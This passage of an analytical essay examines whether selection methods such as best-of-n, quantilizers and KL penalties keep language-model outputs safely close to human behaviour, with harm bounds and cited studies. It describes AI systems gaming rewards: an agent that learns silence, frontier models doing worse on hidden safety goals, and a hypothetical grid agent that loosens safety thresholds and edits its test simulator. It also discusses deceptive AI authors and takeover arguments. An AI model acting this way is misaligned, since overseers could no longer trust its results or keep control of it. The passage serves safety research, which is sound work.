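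A low temperature does something similar, but one token at a time. In the earlier chess example, 40% of players would move the queen and 30% would choose each of two knight moves. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 raises the first letter's probabilities to the fourth power, so the odds of N over Q are 0.6⁴ to 0.4⁴ and the queen moves only 16% of the time. The power distribution with α = 4 raises the probabilities of whole moves to the fourth power, so the queen moves 61% of the time. Karan and Du argue that the power distribution helps with reasoning because it avoids likely first steps that lead only to unlikely solutions.

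Computing these probabilities exactly would mean adding up every possible answer, so the sampler approximates them:

1. The model extends its answer by a block of tokens.
2. The sampler picks a random point in the answer so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The sampler accepts or rejects the new version x′, and repeats this a fixed number of times.
4. It moves on to the next block, although later rewrites can still start in an earlier one.

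It accepts the new version with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(x')^\alpha\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\,q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

where $q(x'\mid x)$ is the chance of proposing x′ when the current version is x. If the model writes its proposals at a temperature of 1, the fraction simplifies to $(p(x')/p(x))^{\alpha-1}$. With α = 4, the sampler always accepts a version that is more likely than the current one, and accepts one that is half as likely an eighth of the time. This is the same kind of rule that the untrained code model got wrong. With enough repetitions, the results follow the power distribution.

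Karan and Du tested their sampler on three small models. With one answer per problem, it nearly matched GRPO on mathematics, the subject used in the GRPO training, and did better on programming and on a test of general helpfulness. With several answers per problem, it solved more problems than GRPO because its answers stayed varied. It needed no checker, but it used much more computation per answer than ordinary sampling.

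This is strong evidence that much of the gain from reward training on such tests comes from abilities the starting model already had. But the sampler selects answers using only the model's own probabilities, so it has the same weakness as a vote. It can replace reward training only where the answers to which the model gives high probability are usually right.

### Is the prior still human?

A base model's abilities don't all come from people. An earlier Qwen model wrote some of the mathematics in the pretraining data for Qwen2.5-Math, which Karan and Du tested, as did Yue and colleagues. Other starting models in these experiments had imitated DeepSeek-R1, which was trained by reward. Reward training can therefore affect a model through its data, even if the model itself was never trained by reward.

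A base model's training data may include text written by earlier models that were trained by reward. This weakens any argument that, because a base model could already solve a problem, imitating people was enough. When Yue and colleagues find a good solution among a base model's samples, it may owe something to an earlier model's reward training. It is hard to say how much, because developers publish little about the share of model-written text in their data. A stricter test would use a model trained only on text from before such models existed, as talkie was for a different purpose.

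Even training text written entirely by people is a selected sample of what people write. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and training methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The newer datasets came from broader collection and better filtering. Filtering is selection before training, and it can give a model a better prior than average human writing would.

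### How fast the prior is improving

Developers measure pretraining loss before reward training, so it gives a rough way to separate the prior from what comes later. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4.

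It then hardly changed for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among models with public weights, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the best models' capability (95% interval 35–75%). That half includes every gain not reflected in the loss, such as gains from imitating stronger models, so it probably overstates the contribution of reward alone.

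The pattern changed in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the OpenAI data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

These small reductions in loss compound over a long text. If the loss falls by d, the typical probability of a 100-token passage rises by a factor of $e^{100d}$. A year at the old rate made such a passage of code about nine times as likely, and a year at the new rate would make it about six million times as likely. Best-of-n would need at least six million samples to raise the chance of that exact passage as much. It may need far fewer to match the improvement on a real problem, because a problem usually has many acceptable solutions.

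The record uses a small sample of code, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. If AI wrote some of the code, a lower loss would also partly reflect how well new models predict the output of older ones. The cause of the acceleration is uncertain. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the fast rate may not last.

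Either way, the prior improved greatly in the same year that AI produced its most striking mathematics. According to OpenAI, groundbreaking results began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Before any training by reward, that model gives a typical 100-token passage of the test code about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

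## What follows for safety arguments that rely on staying close to human behaviour?

Some proposals for safe AI rest on the argument that a system is safer if its outputs stay probable under a prior of ordinary human behaviour. People very rarely cause catastrophes, so a system that behaves much as they do should rarely cause one. But selection gets better results than people do by returning outputs that the prior seldom gives. The rarer those outputs are, the less we can infer about their safety from the safety of ordinary behaviour.

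### Choosing at random from the best outputs

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) formalised the argument in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her proposed system, a quantilizer, needs a trusted distribution over actions, such as a prior learned from people, and a score for each action. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their prior probabilities. It imitates the prior when q is 1, and as q approaches zero it becomes an optimiser restricted to actions with nonzero prior probability.

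Best-of-n sampling can approximate a quantilizer. As Adam Jermyn explains in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, one draws 1/q samples from a model trained on human behaviour and keeps the best.

Suppose the prior gives action a the probability D(a), and the quantilizer gives it Q(a). The quantilizer drops everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest to add up to one, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that the action does, which is zero or more, then

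$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth does at most ten times the prior's expected harm, and one that picks from the top hundredth does at most 100 times. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm might be. MIRI's example is a system told to reduce cancer, which might do so by making another fatal disease more common. If people would almost never do that, the bound gives some protection against it.

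Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee gets a higher average score. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the prior does, all the harm might lie in that action, and then the guarantee would fail. A method can therefore give each action a probability of at most D(a)/q, and it maximizes its average score by giving the highest-scoring actions that full probability.

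### The price of usefulness

Suppose one output in a million from the prior is a useful superhuman solution. To get one reliably, q has to be about one in a million. If one output in a billion is seriously harmful, the guarantee then allows a harm rate of up to one in a thousand. At that rate, a system used a thousand times would have a 63% chance of doing serious harm at least once.

A larger q doesn't lower the limit on risk per useful output. With a q of one in a thousand, the harm rate is at most one in a million, but only one output in a thousand is useful, so people who act on every output still run a risk of up to about one in a thousand for each useful one. Best-of-n shows how weak the guarantee is. A million samples contain an average of 0.001 harmful ones, and the guarantee is only that acting on the best sample does no more expected harm than acting on all million.

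This is a worst case, in which the selector ranks every harmful output among the best. In general, the harm rate after selection is hs/q, where h is the prior's harm rate and s is the share of harmful outputs that score in the top fraction q.

| Share of harmful outputs that score in the top millionth | Harm rate after selection |
|---|---|
| All | One in a thousand |
| 1% | One in 100,000 |
| One in a million (harm and score are unrelated) | One in a billion |

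Most arguments about anchoring are in effect arguments about s. The prior's own harm rate is uncertain too. Using only random samples, developers would need about three billion without a harmful one to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a billion.

### When does the guarantee hold?

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an action's value into a visible score and a hidden part that the designer left out. People's demonstrations limit the hidden part, which costs them at most k on average. If hidden effects are never good, a quantilizer's total value is at least its average visible score minus k/q. The best approach changes when hidden effects can be good:

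| Hidden effects | Approach with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Can be extremely bad, but only moderately good | Quantilizing |
| Can be extremely good, but only moderately bad | Imitating or optimising, depending on the numbers |
| Can be extremely good or extremely bad | Imitating |

Quantilizing loses its guarantee in the last case because an average can hide large harms. Suppose half of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, so the demonstrations look harmless on average. If the harmful half gets higher visible scores, a quantilizer keeps the harms and drops the benefits that had offset them.

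Carey's post *When to use quantilization* treats this last case as the realistic one for a fully general, autonomous system, whose actions could have large and distant effects in either direction. Quantilizing suits narrower tasks where doing a little better than a person is enough. This restriction is serious because it excludes the one-in-a-million solutions.

Carey also tested the method in three simulated games, giving each system a flawed score to maximise:

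- In Mountain Car, the score was how far right a car was, when the real aim was to reach the finish quickly. The optimiser parked on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper, the score was how far a simulated robot leaned forward, when the aim was to travel far without falling. The optimiser leaned forward and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own, but Carey subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, and the optimiser trapped it there.

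The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They beat the optimiser in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only when they imitated the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse in the other two games, so the abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is too strong. Pinball was the only game with a theoretical guarantee.

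The results support moderate selection as a defence against a bad score, but they provide little evidence about extreme selection. Hopper had 3,835 demonstrations, so the top 1% was about 38 of them, and no game was tested at a q anywhere near one in a million.

### Small departures add up

The guarantee applies to a single choice, but most useful work takes many. Suppose a system makes 100 choices and can make any option at most twice as likely as it is under the prior. No single choice looks extreme, but the allowed factor for the whole sequence is $2^{100}$, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. If each choice is between two options that people pick equally often, the system can follow one particular sequence every time, while people would follow it about once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. Searches that check every step are powerful because of the same multiplication.

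MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One remedy is to set a single limit for the whole plan. If a plan of 100 steps may be at most 1,000 times as likely as under the prior, and the system spreads this evenly, each step can be only about 7% more likely. The system could instead use almost all of the limit on one surprising step and do the rest as people would. A limit on the whole plan therefore allows a solution with one unusual idea, but rules out one that is slightly unusual throughout.

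*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient way to calculate such a policy when the world has a finite number of situations and the odds of moving between them are known. Listing the situations is manageable for a small game, but a model that writes text has far too many to list, because every partial text is a different situation.

Developers sometimes also replace the reference model that a penalty keeps the trained model close to. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* did this periodically, using a more recent copy of the model being trained. If the penalty allowed an output to become 1,000 times more likely in each period, five periods would allow it to become 10<sup>15</sup> times more likely than under the original model.

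### A penalty for leaving an imitator

Developers who train language models by reward often add a penalty based on the KL divergence from an earlier version of the model. This resembles quantilizing but gives a much weaker guarantee. A quantilizer with q set to one in a million diverges from its prior by ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, and in the example above it does harm at most 0.1% of the time. A system that keeps its divergence below 13.8 nats by other means could do harm about 70% of the time. KL divergence is an average over outputs, so a few outputs can become far more than a million times as likely while the average stays within the limit.

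Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a further problem. The penalty keeps the system close to a model that only approximates people. Suppose people would never do X, but the model gives it a tiny probability because its training data doesn't rule X out. The model is still very close to people, and a system that copies it exactly incurs no penalty. Yet that system sometimes does X, so its divergence from people is infinite.

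Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the human data, with more weight on simpler ones. One explanation is that people behave normally until some new event happens and then do whatever earns the most reward. The data can't refute this, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the added switch in behaviour takes b bits to describe, this explanation gets at least $2^{-b}$ times the weight of the one without it. Once the event occurs, a reward-seeking system can therefore switch to the new behaviour while adding about b bits in total to its divergence from the imitator, however long the behaviour continues.

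More data barely helps, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. A second model rated how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation was limited to 10 nats in one setting and 20 in another. A one-in-a-million quantilizer falls between these, with a limit of about 14 nats. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing in return. The second model rated each silence as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward.

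The agent used most of its allowance in the first few replies. After that, staying silent used very little more, because Mixtral predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. When comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5 preferred the unmodified model's to the 10-nat agent's about 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat agent's about 89% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total allowance were no closer to normal, and with 20 nats they were further from it. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers track total divergence instead of divergence per token.

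A silent teacher isn't a catastrophe, and no computer can run the ideal imitator in the theorem. But the experiment does show a system finding a simple pattern unlike human behaviour while staying close to an imitator. Its divergence from the imitator was well within the range that a one-in-a-million selection would need.

One proposed remedy is an imitator that is pessimistic about what people might do. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the demonstrators gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability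 is bounded with this kind of imitator in charge. They also proved that requests for help quickly become rarer.

If the real demonstrators are among the plausible models, the pessimistic imitator never overestimates the probability of an action, so staying close to it is at least as strict as staying close to the demonstrators. But nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator, and it would treat an unfamiliar good idea much like an unfamiliar bad one. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that any penalty for unhuman behaviour could limit superhuman performance, and they aim for systems that are "decently" superhuman.

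### What is in the tail?

Plain imitation has a better safety case than reward-seeking with a penalty. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that few people who gained it would accept human extinction. A system that took total control and accepted human extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person.

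Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator would still be dangerous. In one of these, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting well requires deciding what to think about, and that the part of the system making those decisions might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would never have seen its decisions affect anything outside the computation. A model of the world in which its decisions affect only the computation would fit its experience just as well as one in which they affect more, and would be simpler.

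Their argument gives some reason to think that the prior's harm rate is low, but it doesn't show how low. Nobody has had the chance to take over the world with an AI's abilities, so there is little data on the cases that matter. The argument also covers only typical outputs, while selection picks unusual ones, and there are several reasons to think these could be worse than their rarity suggests.

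**Errors by the selector.** *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that when a reward model is accurate only on typical samples, best-of-n can select an unusual answer because the reward model overrates it. The paper's remedy is to lower the scores of atypical answers. This should reduce s, but brilliant solutions are also atypical, so the penalty may exclude the solutions the search is meant to find.

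Current models already show some of this behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that frontier models, without any training on the tasks, earned high visible rewards while doing worse on hidden safety goals. Developers had trained such models by reward on other tasks, so the result is weak evidence about a purely human prior. It still suggests that the priors people would use today produce this behaviour at non-negligible rates.

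Jermyn imagines asking a model for a good person's plan in biology. If we take one sample, the model writes as a typical biologist would. If we take many, the best might imitate a biologist more capable than any alive, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) raises the same concern that brilliant outputs may be most likely when the model predicts that a capable AI is the author.

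Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in a million to a text coming from a very capable AI. If such an AI would give a brilliant answer one time in ten, and a person one time in ten million, then selecting for brilliant answers raises that probability to one in two. The starting probability is likely much higher now, because so much recent text is written by AI.

This makes the selected answers less human, which weakens the anchor to human behaviour, but it doesn't make them harmful unless the model also predicts that a capable AI would be deceptive. Cohen and Hutter answer a related argument about a model that predicts text as if it were part of a story about an AI takeover. They say that human authors can't write a takeover plan that would work in reality, so an imitator wouldn't either. This is persuasive for a single sample, but less so if a selector can test which of a million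 plans would work.

Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. His argument shows only that the guarantee gets weaker as power grows. A commenter on his post replied that a quantilizer should be compared with an unrestricted optimiser, which offers no guarantee, and that an unsafe prior is a bigger problem than the 1/q factor.

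Yudkowsky argues more broadly that any sufficiently powerful plan is dangerous, whatever produced it. If so, the harm comes from what the plan has to accomplish, and a human-like source offers little protection. AI's mathematical results count against applying this view to every superhuman output. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that is better than any people had found, and checking it harms nobody. But an arrangement of spheres isn't a plan for acting in the world, and the view is more plausible for tasks that require changing many things at once against resistance.

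Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a mathematical argument with a similar conclusion. They compare a robot controlled by an untrained network, which would fall over and lie there, with a superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal and rearranges the world to achieve it. The danger comes from competence. They prove that an agent that perfectly optimises a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the goal contains at least this many bits of information about what its designers want:

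$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{u}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right]$$

Here p is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, v is the lowest acceptable value, and u is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal.

How alarming this is depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If p is one in a billion, v is 0.5 and u is 0.01, the formula gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which isn't an impossible amount of data. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be vastly larger, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the others. A second version allows for groups of outcomes with the same value, but real preferences probably generalise in more useful ways.

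The same paper offers some support for anchoring. It proves that, however little information the goal contains, some goal and some strength of KL penalty together do better than the harmless starting behaviour, a result named Goldilocks' law. The proof doesn't show how to find the right strength or how large the gain would be. Its starting behaviour is also that of an agent that knows nothing about the world, which is quite unlike a model of people.

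### Can selection stay clear of the tail?

Some of the gains over human performance come from outputs that are common under the prior. Lowering the temperature removes scattered errors by making the model give its most popular answer more often, which also makes a one-in-a-billion harmful answer even rarer. For single answers, this is reassuring unless the most popular answer is itself harmful. But probability is a flawed measure of how strange a long output is. Suppose a chess model always plays the most popular move, and 40% of people would choose that move each time. The probability that a person would play all 40 moves of a game that way is about one in 10<sup>16</sup>. By the quantilizer's measure, this is an extreme departure from the prior, even though every move is ordinary.

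A second reply is that search near a human policy made chess and Go programs both stronger and better at predicting human moves. Moving away from the original policy can therefore bring a system closer to people, because people also think ahead. But this held only while the search gave the policy enough weight, and we can't judge a program's rarest moves by how well it predicts ordinary ones. A bad move in chess also can't do any harm outside the game.

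A strict checker in a narrow domain gives stronger protection because it limits what selection can return. FunSearch's record cap set is a list of 512 points, which can do little harm however rare it was under the prior. In the formula hs/q, s is tiny because hardly any harmful outputs are also valid solutions. Programs are a harder case because one that passes every test can still contain a backdoor.

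The protection also disappears if the system can change the checker. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages an energy grid and scores well if there are few outages and its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes improve its score but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

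The last reply is to improve the prior gradually. Developers could select slightly better outputs, have people vet them, train a new model on those that pass, and repeat. Suppose each round keeps the best quarter. Ten rounds then select about as strongly as taking the top millionth in one step, since $4^{10}$ is about a million. The table starts from a harm rate of one in a billion and shows the worst case, in which harmful outputs always score in the top quarter.

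| Harmful outputs that vetting removes in each round | Change in harm rate per round | Harm rate after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 4 | One in a thousand |
| 50% | × 2 | One in a million |
| 75% | None | One in a billion |
| 90% | × 0.4 | One in 10 trillion |

If vetting catches more than three quarters of harmful outputs in every round, the final model is safer than the original as well as more capable. One large jump gives people only one chance to catch a problem, when the outputs are hardest to judge.

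The calculation assumes that the vetters are equally likely to catch every kind of harm. If 1% of the harmful outputs are of a kind they can never recognise, the rate of those outputs grows fourfold each round and ends up at one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original harm rate from all causes. By the later rounds, the vetters would also be judging work better than their own. A commenter suggested a gradual method of this kind to Jermyn, repeatedly asking the model for a fairly good biologist's research while training on its own outputs slowly raises the standard it associates with that request. Jermyn replied that this might avoid a sudden switch from human-like authors to AI-like ones, but didn't find it very comforting, since there could be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model.
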